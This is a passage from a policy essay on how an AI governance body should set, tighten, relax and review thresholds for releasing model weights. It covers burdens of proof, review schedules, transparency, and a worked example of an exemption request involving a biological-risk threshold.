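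An absolute ban on reducing the margin would be too rigid for a weights threshold. The first threshold will be based partly on guesses, and "at least double" could turn out to be stricter than the danger warrants. A ban would also prevent the body from granting an exemption after an equivalent model became public. A high burden of proof for reductions would guard against careless relaxation while letting the body correct its mistakes.

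Tightening a threshold also needs protection against misuse, since closed-weight companies could exploit a low standard of evidence to block a rival. ARI's emergency orders are a good precedent. They would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them, so an outsider would soon examine the evidence.

### A revision rule

The body should review the technical annex every six months and the rule itself once a year. Anthropic moved from testing every three months to every six because the shorter interval pushed its teams to prioritize frequent testing over improving their methods. An incident, a new elicitation technique or an outside release should also start a review, because six months is too long to wait after any of these. The table lists the evidence for tightening or relaxing a threshold.

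| Reason | Enough to tighten | Needed to relax |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | One credible incident or trial, even before anyone repeats it | Trials large enough to rule out the harm in the rule, repeated by an independent team |
| Elicitation | A technique attackers could afford raises scores | Proof that earlier tests used help attackers could not get |
| Defences | A defence fails, or attackers find a way around it | A defence already in use, with measured results |
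| Equivalent model | Public models prove more dangerous in combination | Weights anyone can download, matched step by step |

A member's lost revenue, a rival's announcement, the number of models above the threshold and difficulty in complying are not grounds for changing a threshold. Anthropic tries not to weaken its own safety goals "simply because we are unable to achieve them", which is a good principle.

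Anyone who proposes temporarily tightening a threshold should have to show that the evidence is credible and that a dangerous release could happen before a full review ends. The body should make the change permanent only if it finds the danger more likely than not. Anyone who proposes a looser threshold should have to show with 95% confidence that the change would not allow the harm described in the rule. For an exemption, they should have to show with the same confidence that the new model is not meaningfully stronger than the public one.

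The threshold would stay in force while the body considered a request to relax it, so opponents of the change could block it by delaying. The body should have to answer within 90 days. If it missed that deadline, the developer could take the request to the supervisor. Every two years, the body should have to justify the threshold again with current evidence. If it couldn't, the threshold would remain, but the confidence required to relax it would fall from 95% to more than 50%.

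The body should publish its reasons for every decision, including refusals to change a threshold. Anthropic keeps a public log that gives the date of each version and the reasons for the changes, along with a marked-up comparison with the old text for most of the recent versions. The body should also publish who asked for the change, which reference models get a different verdict, which members have a model waiting for release, and why any governor disagreed.

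Suppose a Chinese developer publishes the weights of a model above the biological threshold in March, and an American member asks for an exemption to publish a similar model. Testers find the two models equal at four steps of an attack, but the member's model is clearly better at the fifth, where teams most often fail. The body should refuse, publish the comparison without naming the step, and let the member lend the weights to universities under contract. If the Chinese developer releases a version in June that matches the member's model at the fifth step, the member can apply again, and the body should probably agree.
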